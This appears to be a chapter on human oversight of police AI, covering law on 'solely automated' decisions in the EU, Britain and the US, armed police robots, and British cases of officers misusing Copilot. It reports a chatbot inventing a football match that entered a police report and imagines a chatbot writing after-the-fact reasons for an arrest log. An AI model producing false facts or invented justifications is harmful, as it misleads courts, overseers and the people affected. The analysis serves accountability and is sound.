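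The best way to find out whether a check works is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. White and colleagues suggest putting known matches into the lists that passport staff review. Draft One has an optional setting that inserts obvious mistakes, which the officer must remove before finishing the report, but these test only whether somebody read the draft. A force would learn more by planting subtler errors, such as changing a red bicycle to a blue one, in 20 of its 1,000 drafts. If reviewers noticed six of the 20, they would probably be catching about 30% of similar errors, and the chief constable would know why corrections had fallen. The force would have to correct the other 14 before sending out the reports.

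### When a human check protects the machine

Few institutions have to produce such evidence before they rely on human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make matters worse because a promise of human oversight makes a flawed or controversial system look safe enough to adopt. The promise also lets the agency and the supplier shift responsibility to the person overseeing the algorithm, much as Elish described.

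VioGén fits this account well. Eticas explains that a 2015 Spanish law provides for audits of automated government decisions only if no human takes part in the decision. VioGén falls outside that rule because officers can change its score, though they hardly ever do.

A weak check is better than none if the force would have used the software anyway. Reviewers who catch 30% of the errors in 50 bad drafts prevent 15 bad reports. But the promise of review may have persuaded the force to buy software it would otherwise have rejected, or to skip tests that would have exposed a fault. In that case the weak check is not better than none, because the 35 bad reports that reviewers miss might never have existed without it. How often this happens is hard to measure, because nobody records the systems that a force would have turned down.

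Under Green's proposal, people could still check an algorithm's output, but an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan before the agency adopted the system. For a face search, that would mean testing officers on realistic lists of lookalikes before the first arrest and publishing how many false matches they accepted.

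## Laws that reserve police decisions for people

Most laws on automated police decisions forbid decisions "based solely" on a machine's output. They require a person to take part, but they don't require the kind of evidence Green wants, which would show that the person's check works.

Suppose the face search returns Cole's photograph with a high score. An officer compares it with the still from the shop for ten seconds and clicks "approve", and two colleagues arrest Cole at his flat. Nobody has checked his phone or asked his sister where he was. The officer lacked the time and information to decide properly, but could have clicked "reject", so a person did take part in the decision. Whether the arrest is lawful depends partly on where it happens, because the law differs between Lyon, Leeds and Detroit.

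### The European rule on automated decisions

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive, sets rules on police use of personal data that member states must write into their own law. Article 11 requires them to prohibit decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, as an arrest clearly does. A state may still authorise such decisions by law if it provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as the biometric data in a face search, also need suitable measures to protect the person's rights.

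Article 11 does not define "solely". On a literal reading, the officer's click would take Cole's arrest outside the prohibition. European data protection authorities rejected that reading in 2018, in guidance on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law that covers most other uses of personal data. They wanted the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. An officer who looked only at two photographs would fail that test. However, the guidance does not bind courts and was not about the police.

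The EU's Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had calculated the score. The company argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, people would have been left without protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which knew how it worked, would not have made a decision.

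*SCHUFA* was a ruling on the GDPR, which does not apply to criminal investigations by the police, but Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive uses very similar words. A court that applied the same reasoning in Lyon would want to know how often officers reject a match. If they approve nearly all of them, the search might count as the decision, even though an officer clicks to approve the match. VioGén's risk scores, which Spanish officers rarely changed, might also count as decisions.

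The police could reply that the Court was worried about two organisations each avoiding responsibility, whereas the Lyon police run the search and make the arrest themselves. That difference is real, but it seems a poor reason to give Cole less protection than a borrower.

EU law gives people a weaker right to an explanation of automated decisions when the police make them than when a company does. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer whom a phone company had refused a contract was entitled to know how their data had been used to produce the credit assessment. That right comes from a clause in the GDPR about the logic of automated decisions. The Law Enforcement Directive has no such clause in its list of what police must disclose on request, and states may restrict disclosure of the listed information to protect an investigation.

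The Court also considered human review in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case closer to policing. The law at issue had computers screen airline passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime, and required a person to review each match. The Court noted that reviewers had found at least five out of six flagged people to be false matches in 2018 and 2019. A rejection rate that high shows that the reviewers were not approving matches automatically. The Court still required review to follow objective criteria, so that officers would treat similar passengers alike.

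### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act (2024) bans some uses of AI and classes others as high-risk, which brings extra duties for suppliers and users. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act bans anyone from using AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling or personality traits. Profiling here means using software to evaluate personal characteristics, such as behaviour or economic situation.

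A police force therefore may not give every young man on Cole's estate a robbery score calculated from his age, address and family. But it may use AI to support a human assessment of Cole that is already based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity", such as the stolen phone connecting to the network on his street. The ban does not cover maps that forecast where crime will happen.

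Under the European Commission's guidelines, any fact that police add to a profile must be real, substantial and meaningful, so that they cannot escape the AI Act's ban by adding a trivial one. The ban still does not cover many bad predictions. The Dutch probation service used a program called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending, until an investigation found that it had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. The justice ministry told the service to adjust the program or stop using it. The ban would probably not have covered OxRec if probation officers also assessed the person themselves, based on the offence.

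The ban took effect in February 2025. A year later, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement of it or of the Act's other bans.

Cole's face search is in the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Biometrics* guidance gives an almost identical example, in which AI identifies a burglary suspect from a private security camera. Software that follows a man from camera to camera by the colour of his clothes is not in this category, because it does not use biometric data. A search of the bus footage for a grey hood would probably fall outside these rules for the same reason.

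*Article 14* of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and reject its output, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since people in one face-matching experiment followed the labels even after researchers told them not to.

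*Article 26* in turn requires police to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles cover information, skill and authority, which are three of the things an officer needs. Neither sets a minimum time for a check, although a court might treat time as part of the necessary support.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes Cole's face search. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. However, the EU or a member state can exempt police from this rule by law if it considers two checks disproportionate. The rule may achieve less than it seems to, because two officers could each look at the same photographs for ten seconds, and a lookalike who fools one may well fool the other.

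Article 26 is more directly relevant to Cole's arrest. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect based solely on the result of a face search of recorded images. They must also record each search in the case file, which would help his lawyer. In some cases they need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority within 48 hours, but not when they are first trying to identify a suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. A search that starts from the shop's footage would probably be exempt.

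Cole cannot rely on most of these rules yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. According to the National Law Review, the deadline for law enforcement and some other uses moved from August 2026 to December 2027.

| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
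| No predicting crimes from profiling alone | 2 February 2025 |
| No adverse decision based solely on a live face match | 2 February 2025 |
| Human oversight, the two-person check, and no adverse decision based solely on a search of recorded images | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for older police systems without significant design changes | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The last row gives police a reason to buy early. A force that starts using a face search tool in November 2027 and does not change the tool's design may have until August 2030 to comply.

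The dates also create an odd difference between live matches and matches from recorded footage. Recital 35, in the Act's introductory text, explains that police should take no adverse decision based solely on a live match, and the binding version of that rule already applies. If police had identified Cole through a live camera as he walked past, he could invoke it today. Because they found him by searching recorded footage, he must rely on Article 11 of the older Directive and persuade a court that ten seconds of human attention did not count.

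### What Britain changed in 2026

Britain's *Data Protection Act 2018* originally followed the European rule, barring police from taking a significant decision solely by automated means unless the law required or authorised it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that rule with four new sections, 50A to 50D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

The general prohibition now covers only decisions that rely at least partly on sensitive data, such as data about race or health, or the biometric data used in a face search. Police may still automate these decisions if the law requires or authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented to all the processing involved.

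Police may take other significant decisions by machine alone if they tell the person affected about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and let them obtain human intervention. They can omit these safeguards where necessary for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

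Number-plate records are not usually sensitive data. Suppose software compares them with the times of recent robberies and lists a driver's car for officers to stop. If listing the car is a significant decision, the police would once have needed legal authority to let software make it alone. Now they may only need to have a person review it soon afterwards, without telling the driver, and officers may already have stopped the car by then.

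The new definition is more helpful to Cole. A decision is solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement", so a token click should not be enough to take it out of that category. The Act does not list what makes involvement meaningful, but it requires police to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. This may help little with a face match, which identifies someone rather than evaluating their behaviour.

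The government can fill this gap with regulations, if both Houses of Parliament approve them. The regulations could specify either that a ten-second approval is meaningful or that it never is.

In Leeds, Cole's lawyer would argue that the officer's involvement was meaningless, so the force had taken a prohibited decision using biometric data. The force would reply that a trained officer had looked at the match and was free to reject it. The Act gives a court little guidance on which argument to accept.

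Cole has a better argument in ordinary arrest law. Under *O'Hara*, the constable who arrests him must personally have reasonable grounds for suspicion, and a match alone looks like weak grounds. A judge would examine how good the grounds were. If they were not good enough, Cole could sue for false imprisonment even if the officer's involvement in approving the match had been meaningful.

English judges have also refused to accept a human check as a substitute for testing the software. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the force had not done enough to find out whether its live facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The force argued that an officer reviewed every match before anyone acted on it, but the Court held that this did not fulfil the force's duty to investigate possible bias, and noted that people also make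 mistakes when identifying others. It also held that the force's rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras.

Britain still has no general law on AI. In *Who governs the algorithm?*, Winch (2026), a former police superintendent, points out that nobody would expect police to receive new powers without parliamentary scrutiny and asks why AI should be different. Winch wants a person involved in every decision and independent committees to advise on new tools. In December 2025, the Home Office began consulting on a law specifically for facial recognition.

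### Detroit and the American states

The United States has no general federal law against automated police decisions. White House guidance issued in April 2025 requires federal agencies to maintain human oversight of AI that has serious effects on people, but it does not bind the city police and sheriffs who make most arrests. The Constitution requires probable cause for an arrest, and a court might well find that a facial recognition match alone is not enough, but it would usually rule on this only after the suspect had been arrested.

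Suspects have better protection in Detroit because of what happened to Robert Williams. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and to change how its police use face searches. Police may not arrest someone solely because of a match, or solely because of a match followed by a photo line-up. They may hold the line-up only if independent and reliable evidence connects the suspect with the crime. The city also agreed to review cases going back to 2017 in which police used a face search to get an arrest warrant.

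Cole's arrest would break these rules no matter how long the officer had looked at the photographs, because the police had no other evidence against him. The rule on line-ups is particularly valuable, because it would have prevented the line-up that led to Williams's arrest. But the settlement binds only Detroit, and a court can enforce it for only four years.

Some states have passed similar rules. Washington's 2020 law forbids police to use a face match as the sole basis for probable cause. Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, requires additional, independently obtained evidence. Washington also requires "meaningful human review" when government agencies use facial recognition for decisions with legal effects. It defines this as review by a trained person with authority to change the decision, so a ten-second review by such an officer could qualify.

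These rules protect a defendant only if the defence knows that police ran a search. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence information about the facial recognition system that had helped identify the defendant, including its error rate. Without such information, a defence lawyer may see a witness's identification in the file and never learn that a facial recognition search led police to show the witness the defendant's photograph.

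Utah and California have laws on police reports written with AI. Since May 2025, Utah has required a notice on any report that an officer writes wholly or partly with generative AI. The officer must also certify that they have read the report and checked its accuracy. California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires a notice that names the program, and the officer must sign that the facts are true. Police there must also keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report, along with a record of who used the program and which footage it drew on.

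Under either California's or Utah's law, an officer could sign a report after ten seconds. In California, a defence lawyer could then compare the draft with the signed report. If the two were identical and the footage contradicted both, the lawyer could ask the officer in court how they had checked the draft. A supplier could not sell California's police a program that discards the original draft, as Draft One did. Utah's law relies much more on the officer's signature.

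### Two ways around "solely"

The word "solely" applies to different things in these laws. In Article 11 and the British Act, it concerns whether a person is involved in the decision, so police may try to comply by giving someone a token role. In Washington's and Maryland's laws and the AI Act's rules on face matches, it concerns the basis for the decision. Police may try to meet that requirement by citing an additional fact, even one with little value as evidence.

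Suppose that 10 of every 100 top matches are wrong, and that before arresting Cole an officer notes that he lives within three miles of the shop. The arrest no longer rests solely on the match. But if the database contains mostly local people, perhaps nine of the ten innocent lookalikes also live within three miles, so checking the distance would rule out only one of them. Checking whether the suspect lives on the street where the stolen phone was last located would probably rule out all ten, since few lookalikes would live there.

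The officer could even claim that the ten-second comparison was a second basis for the arrest. That claim should fail, because the comparison added no new evidence. Maryland's requirement of independently obtained evidence guards against it much better than the word "solely" does. So does Detroit's requirement that the evidence connect the suspect with the crime, because living nearby does not meet it.

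A rule that requires independent evidence is also easier to enforce than one that requires meaningful involvement. A judge can check whether the file contains independent evidence, such as a phone record. To decide whether an officer was really thinking, the judge would need to know how long the check took, what was on the screen and how often that officer rejects a match, and police might not keep this information.

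The police could object that they sometimes have no time to collect more evidence. But if a live camera matches a man entering a railway station to someone wanted for murder, they already have evidence against the wanted man and only need to establish that this is him. An officer can check his identity before arresting him. The objection is stronger when a face match is the only evidence linking a suspect to a killing and police fear another attack. A law could allow an arrest on a face match alone in that emergency, but not for the theft of a phone.

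Evidence rules only partly replace human involvement. A machine could collect a match, a phone location and a travel record, and order Cole's arrest without anyone reading the evidence. The arrest would rest on good evidence, but nobody would have considered inviting him to the station instead. To secure both accuracy and mercy, a law would have to require independent evidence and a person with time to consider it.

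Both kinds of rule also protect suspects better than victims. If software recommends closing the student's case and an officer agrees in ten seconds, the laws on face matches don't apply. The student could argue that the decision significantly affected him under Article 11, or had a "similarly significant adverse effect" under the British Act, but these provisions cover the closing of a victim's case less obviously than a suspect's loss of liberty.

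Cilevičs (2020) anticipated much of this problem in *Justice by algorithm*, a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Cilevičs warned that time pressure and reluctance to depart from a recommendation could lead officers to effectively abdicate their responsibilities. The report's proposals include confirming that a system works in its particular setting before police start using it. That would bring the law closer to Green's position, but the Assembly can only recommend such measures to governments.

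### Robots that people control

Laws on automated decisions do not cover the best-known killing by a police robot, because officers made the decision to kill and controlled the robot throughout. On 7 July 2016, a gunman shot dead five police officers at a protest in Dallas and then took cover in a college building. After negotiations failed, police killed him with explosives carried by a remote-controlled robot. The legal issue was whether the officers were justified in using deadly force. According to WORLD's *Policing robots make the rounds*, a grand jury chose not to charge them.

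A California law requires elected officials to approve police policies on military equipment, including some robots. On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots to kill when lives were in imminent danger and other options were inadequate. Only a few senior officers could authorise this. A week later, after a public outcry, the board reversed its decision. Police in Oakland had also considered arming a robot, but Isaacs and colleagues note that they decided against it.

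San Francisco's policy met the demand that a person should decide, and specified which people. Opponents were still not satisfied, and many did not want police to have the weapon at all. They could reasonably fear that officers would use deadly force sooner if doing so did not put them at risk. Supporters could reply that an officer in less danger has more time to think and less reason to panic. Both effects are plausible, and the one killing in Dallas is not enough evidence to tell which is stronger.

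Legislators in several states have since proposed limits on armed robots, but WORLD reported in 2025 that none of the bills had passed. Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot Spot, supports a Massachusetts bill that would ban most weapons on robots. Some states already had rules for drones. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015, after its legislature narrowed a bill that would also have banned less lethal weapons.

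Isaacs and colleagues suggest extending the laws that govern officers' conduct to robots and adding further safeguards. A case in Lubbock, Texas, shows how this could work. Police sent a robot to a motel where an armed man had barricaded himself in a room. It fired tear gas through the window, and when he jumped out, its operators rolled it on top of him and pinned him until officers could arrest him. Under the proposal, the operators would have to justify pinning him much as an officer would have to justify kneeling on him. They might need to be more cautious than an officer, because they could not feel how hard the robot was pressing.

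Existing law is less suited to deadly force by robots, because a remote operator can rarely claim self-defence. A legislature could allow a robot to kill only when someone is in immediate danger and police cannot move that person away or contain the attacker. Under that rule, the killing in Dallas would have been lawful only if the gunman could still have shot someone while the police waited.

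## Rules for detectives who use AI, and the cases behind them

Laws on automated decisions do little to control detectives who ask a chatbot for help with a case. Police forces mostly control this through their own policies. Four British cases that became public between late 2025 and September 2026 show how such policies can fail. At least three involve Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that comes with ordinary office software. Inspectors or judges have established the main facts in two cases, and the other two are still allegations.

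### The football match that Copilot invented

Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025 without any away supporters. On 16 October the city council's Safety Advisory Group had backed West Midlands Police's wish that Maccabi fans get no tickets. After heavy public criticism, the group asked the police to put their evidence in writing. In their report of 24 October, the police wrote that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but the two clubs never played that match.

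*Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the Chief Inspector of Constabulary to the Home Secretary, reports that someone at the force told inspectors the match came from a Copilot search. That person called it "an AI hallucination", meaning a false statement that a language model produces as if it were fact.

The invented match first appeared eight days after the original decision, so it did not cause that decision. It still mattered because the group had promised to use the written report to reconsider the ban. Other AI output had reached the group before it decided. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, describes a police letter of 10 October about disorder around Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam. Some of the letter's questionable claims came from an AI search, though the committee does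 not specify which. One of the questionable claims was that "people were thrown into the river". Dutch police told the inspectors about one such person, a Maccabi supporter apparently thrown into a canal by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

People also made mistakes without Copilot. According to the written report, 5,000 officers had policed the Amsterdam match. The Dutch police told inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a different match in Paris. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called the figure a "professional assumption". His force had good reason to expect protests and disorder, but Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had led it to overstate the part Maccabi's supporters had played in Amsterdam. In the Dutch experiment on AI advice, officers trusted advice more when it matched what they already thought, which suggests that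 officers with this bias may be too ready to trust a chatbot that agrees with them.

Anyone who had looked up West Ham's fixtures would have found the error in a minute or two. The force's intelligence unit should have validated the material, but some of it never went through the unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report.

The force then struggled to find out what its staff had done. Guildford told MPs on 1 December that the match had come from "social media scraping". On 6 January 2026 he told them that the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. He corrected this by letter six days later. Others in the force knew about Copilot by then, but nobody had told him, so the committee accepted that he had not misled it intentionally. It also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. If the person who ran the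 search had saved it with the report, Guildford could have answered correctly the first time.

Guildford retired that January. In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, announced that it was investigating him, three serving officers and a staff member. Guildford, one of the officers and the staff member face allegations of gross misconduct, which is serious enough to justify dismissal. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC appears to have published no findings by early December 2026.

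### Two officers in Derbyshire

In June 2026 Derbyshire Constabulary confirmed that it was investigating an officer for allegedly using AI to create evidence in several cases. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* reported that the allegations could amount to perverting the course of justice and that police had made no arrests. Henrys's *Police officer being investigated ‘for using AI to create evidential material’* also reported that prosecutors had begun contacting defence teams and courts in cases that might be affected.

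In August, Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) reported that the detective had allegedly told a chatbot to write case paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions. By then the force had suspended the detective and several rape convictions were under review, but nobody had brought charges. If the allegation is true, prosecutors in those cases decided whether to charge using files written to make the cases look strong. The reviews will be hard on the victims whatever they find, and also on the defendants if the convictions are unsafe.

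The second investigation concerns a senior detective in the same force. The IOPC (2026) lists allegations that the detective used AI to create policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions, and that the detective gave it sensitive operational and personal data. Derbyshire Constabulary referred the matter to the IOPC on 23 June after an internal review, and LBC's *Police watchdog investigating detective over ‘inappropriate’ use of AI* (2026) reports that the IOPC's investigation began in August. HuffPost Greece's *Βρετανία*, relaying British news reports, describes the detective as a chief inspector who allegedly used AI for decision logs, and says the officer in the criminal case is a different person. Neither investigation appears to have finished by early December 2026.

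Derbyshire had allowed officers to use Copilot since May 2025 to draft reports and summarise information, provided they entered no operational, sensitive or personal data. A detective could hardly get help with a real decision log without breaking that condition. The same is true of most police reports, since nearly all contain names, addresses or details of an investigation. An officer who read the policy quickly might remember the permission to draft reports and not notice that the condition rules out most of them.

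### Why a decision log needs the detective's own reasons

A decision log exists so that other people can test the detective's reasoning. An entry written by AI can defeat that purpose even if every sentence in it is sensible.

Suppose a detective arrests Cole at midnight because the face match looks convincing and the shift is about to end. The next morning, the detective asks a chatbot for a log entry explaining why the arrest was necessary. The chatbot writes that the detective considered inviting Cole to the station, took account of his settled address, and decided that Cole might get rid of the knife if the police waited. These would have been good reasons, but the detective did not think of any of them at the time of the arrest.

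An honest entry might have been "Match looks good, bringing him in." A supervisor who read that would have seen the mistake and might have released Cole. The invented entry hides the mistake and makes the detective look careful. It could also make an unlawful arrest look lawful, because English law requires that the constable had grounds for suspicion and believed the arrest necessary at the time of the arrest. If Cole's lawyer asks in court when the detective considered a voluntary interview, the detective must either admit that the entry is false or lie under oath.

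Writing the entry beforehand can also improve the decision. A detective who has to explain at midnight why Cole cannot come in on Monday may find there is no good reason. A detective who has a chatbot write the entry loses that chance to reconsider.

The Derbyshire allegations go beyond adding reasons after a decision, because they include using AI to create the policy decisions themselves. If a detective copied a chatbot's decision into a log without thinking about it, readers of the log would believe that a person had made what was really a solely automated decision.

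Detectives could invent reasons before AI, and New York's officers filled in millions of stop forms without it. But the invented reasons were often crude and repetitive, which helped a judge see through them. A chatbot can write a plausible reason that fits the facts of each case in seconds. Experienced detectives' logs were already hard to interpret, and with AI even a careless detective can produce a log full of alternatives.

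Detectives can still use AI for the log. Software could turn a detective's dictated reasons into clean text, much as a colleague might. A chatbot could also suggest something useful before the decision, such as that the student might owe somebody money. An honest entry would then be: "Copilot raised a possible debt. Student hesitated about the rucksack, so worth checking. Asking to see messages." The detective really held that reason, even though the idea came from a machine.

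### The victim statement in *R v Gibson*

Jerome Gibson received a 44-month sentence after pleading guilty to offences including causing grievous bodily harm and threatening someone with a blade. At the sentencing hearing, prosecutors relied on a victim personal statement (a victim's account of how a crime has affected them) that a police officer had written with Copilot. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes the case.

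The officer uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview to Copilot and asked for a statement that would put the offence in a higher category of harm. He quoted the sentencing guideline and said the goal was the longest possible sentence and a statement so moving that a judge would "weep when reading" it.

The sentencing judge recognised the statement as advocacy and relied only on a few facts that the victim had given in the interview, including that Gibson wore a balaclava and that she feared he meant to kill her. On 22 September 2026 the Court of Appeal therefore found that the statement had not increased the sentence, and rejected this ground of Gibson's appeal. But the court called the officer's conduct "deplorable". It held that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way and that nobody should rely on such a statement in a criminal case.

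In Gibson's case, the statement's wording served the officer's purpose instead of the victim's. This was not hallucination, so an officer who checked the statement against the transcript might have found every fact there and still missed the problem. British police often write statements for witnesses, which is proper if the statement contains the witness's own uninfluenced account and the witness reads and adopts it. A judge who suspects that a police officer wrote the emotional passages may also give less weight to what the victim really felt.

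Dolan and Hill argue that the court was criticising the corruption of evidence, and that AI was only the means. That seems right, since the officer could have written a manipulative statement by hand. Using Copilot made this easier, but it also meant he typed out his intention, which a handwritten draft would not have revealed.

The officer has since been removed from frontline duties and is under investigation over this and other cases. Dolan and Hill do not name his force. The officer in the Derbyshire criminal case was also taken off frontline duties, but that is not enough to conclude that the two officers are the same person.

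### A call to pause and a warning about accidents

The Derbyshire criminal investigation became public in the same week as the launch of Police.AI, a national centre that helps forces in England and Wales adopt AI. Its head, Alex Murray, had found that several forces were using commercial tools for court statements before anyone had properly assessed them. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* reports that he intervened to stop some of this and said that police needed to "slow it down a bit". AI Directory reports that he also warned forces against using AI to prepare disclosure schedules, the lists of material that the defence may be entitled to see. He still supports using AI to search CCTV and sort child abuse images.

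Murray wants technology in the justice system to be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt". That is the standard for convicting a defendant, and it is hard to turn into a test for software. Suppose a case file contains 50 documents drafted by AI, each with a 99% chance of containing no serious error. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that the file contains at least one serious error is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%.

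The pause is unlikely to last. Police.AI is developing its own tools to prepare and check case files, with pilots in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027. It has promised strict standards and a public register of how forces use AI. But Police.AI's job is to spread AI through the police, which gives it a reason to judge its own products favourably, so someone independent should test them before the rollout.

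Murray also said that every force has a good policy on Copilot, which includes the instruction "Check everything that it produces". But in October 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), warned that officers could commit misconduct by accident because they did not understand what their force allowed. Its director general, Rachel Watson, wrote to the National Police Chiefs' Council to call for clear conditions of use, regular updates, and training in how to apply AI at work. The IOPC was then running two independent investigations into alleged gross misconduct involving AI. Forces had handled other cases themselves without telling the IOPC, and Watson advised them to refer any case they were unsure about.

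National guidance leaves much of this detail to forces. The police chiefs' covenant of 2023 requires AI to support human judgement, but an officer could sincerely think Copilot was supporting theirs while it wrote a decision log. A useful policy would give examples. It might allow officers to use AI to summarise a published law, require approval before they use it to transcribe an interview, and forbid them to use it to generate reasons for an arrest. Clearer rules would help the confused officer Watson has in mind, but they would do less to stop an officer who asks AI for a statement that will make a judge weep, because he would probably know that was wrong without any training.

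### What each rule would have caught

The table applies five common safeguards to the invented match, the Gibson statement and a decision log of the kind alleged in Derbyshire. It leaves out the Derbyshire criminal case because too little is public about what the officer allegedly did.

| Safeguard | Invented match | Gibson statement | AI-written decision log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on permitted uses | Doubtful, since the search was apparently unauthorised | Only if the officer obeyed | Only if the detective obeyed |
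| Own reasons recorded first | No | No | Yes, if the force checks the times |
| Saved prompts and drafts | Would have revealed the source | Yes, the prompt shows the aim | Yes |
| Disclosure of AI use | Would have prompted a check | Yes, if the defence could see the prompt | Yes, if the defence could see the prompt |
| Checking against original evidence | Yes | Probably not | No, because no document records what the detective thought |

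Recording reasons first is the best protection for decision logs. A detective would write a short entry, which the system would time-stamp and lock, and only then ask a chatbot what they had missed. Any resulting changes would go in a second entry. This takes almost no extra time, because the detective has to write the first entry anyway. The nearest evidence is from face matching, where seeing a computer's or another person's answer changed what people decided. Nobody appears to have tested the rule on decision logs, and a dishonest detective could consult a chatbot on a private phone before writing the first entry.

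Saved prompts would help in more kinds of case, and a computer can save them automatically, but an officer would then have to read them to decide which ones the defence should see. If a detective sends 40 prompts a day for 120 working days, the case will produce 4,800 exchanges, which would take 80 hours to review at a minute each. Hertfordshire's officers have already had a smaller version of this problem with drafts of witness statements. A force could reduce the work by keeping each investigation's prompts in a separate folder and discouraging detectives from using a chatbot for trivial questions.

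Some American police departments have turned off safeguards in their AI software. Axon's Draft One can require a minimum amount of editing and insert obvious errors in a draft. Mother Jones obtained records from departments that used it and reported in *Government documents show police disabling AI oversight tools* (2025) that almost all of them had turned such features off. Axon told the police in Lafayette, Indiana, that reports would carry a notice of AI use by default, but added, "You can easily turn this off," and the police did so. A police captain there later wrote that he could "almost guarantee" that such reports had been used in plea deals, in which case the defendants would have had no simple way to find out.

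### Telling the court

Prosecutors and defence lawyers can't ask for a prompt or a draft unless they know that AI was used. A case in Maricopa County, Arizona, shows that a vague notice may not be enough. On 29 October 2026 a state trooper arrested a man who had allegedly driven at over 100 miles an hour. The trooper reported smelling alcohol and finding open containers in the car. The written report ended with a notice that it "was generated with assistance from Truleo AI" and that all the facts were "based solely on the officer's account".

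The court commissioner, Daniel Fenzel, released the man. According to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* (2026), the trooper had not attached the original account on which the narrative was based, so Fenzel could not tell how much of the narrative the AI had written and could not decide whether there was probable cause. Prosecutors later charged the man.

The notice showed that the trooper had used AI but gave the court nothing to check. A more useful one might have read: "I dictated my account at 1.15 a.m. Truleo arranged it into paragraphs. I checked the speed and test results against the video. My recording and the first draft are attached." *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reported on 24 November that the county's prosecutors had sent police agencies an email about disclosure that warned them about AI in written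 narratives. Standard wording for such notices would help only if officers had to fill in what the software did in each case. If every report ended with the same sentence, a judge would, like Fenzel, have nothing to check.

The ruling could also encourage officers to hide their use of AI. If the trooper had left the notice out, Fenzel would probably have found probable cause, since the account described strong evidence. Some American states now require notices, but elsewhere courts may have to penalise concealment more heavily than a badly worded disclosure.

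Officers will also have to defend their reports in person. In Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026), the police lawyer Eric Atstupenas advises agencies to be ready to explain who wrote a report and whether anyone reviewed it, and to prove how it was made. He cites a federal judge in Chicago who questioned the credibility of immigration agents after at least one had used ChatGPT to help prepare a use-of-force report. The judge had also found differences between official accounts and the video.

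Police may also need to ask witnesses about their use of AI. In *R v FGD* (2026), a prosecution witness used AI to generate challenging questions about their own account and suggested answers. Bond Solon's *Court of Appeal warns that AI use by witnesses may amount to* (2026) explains that the English Court of Appeal said this can amount to prohibited coaching, but overturned the trial judge's decision to halt the case. A detective's saved prompts would not include what a witness had typed at home, so the officer taking the statement would have to ask.

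### The time it takes to check

Arizona's state police already had a stricter policy than the notice suggested. WOKV's *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* reports that troopers must complete training before using Truleo, and must compare each draft with the body-camera footage and other evidence and correct any errors. A supervisor must then review the report. The court could not tell from the notice whether the trooper had followed this policy in the October case.

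Comparing a draft with the footage is much better than reading it to see whether it sounds right, but it can take more time than the software saves. In Fox News' *Arizona sheriff’s office utilizing new AI program*, a deputy in Pima County demonstrated Draft One by finishing a report in five minutes that would normally have taken him 30. If the recording lasts 40 minutes and the deputy watches all of it, the report takes 45 minutes, which is 15 more than it would have taken without AI. Watching only the passages that support an arrest would be quicker, but the deputy might miss something that helps the suspect.

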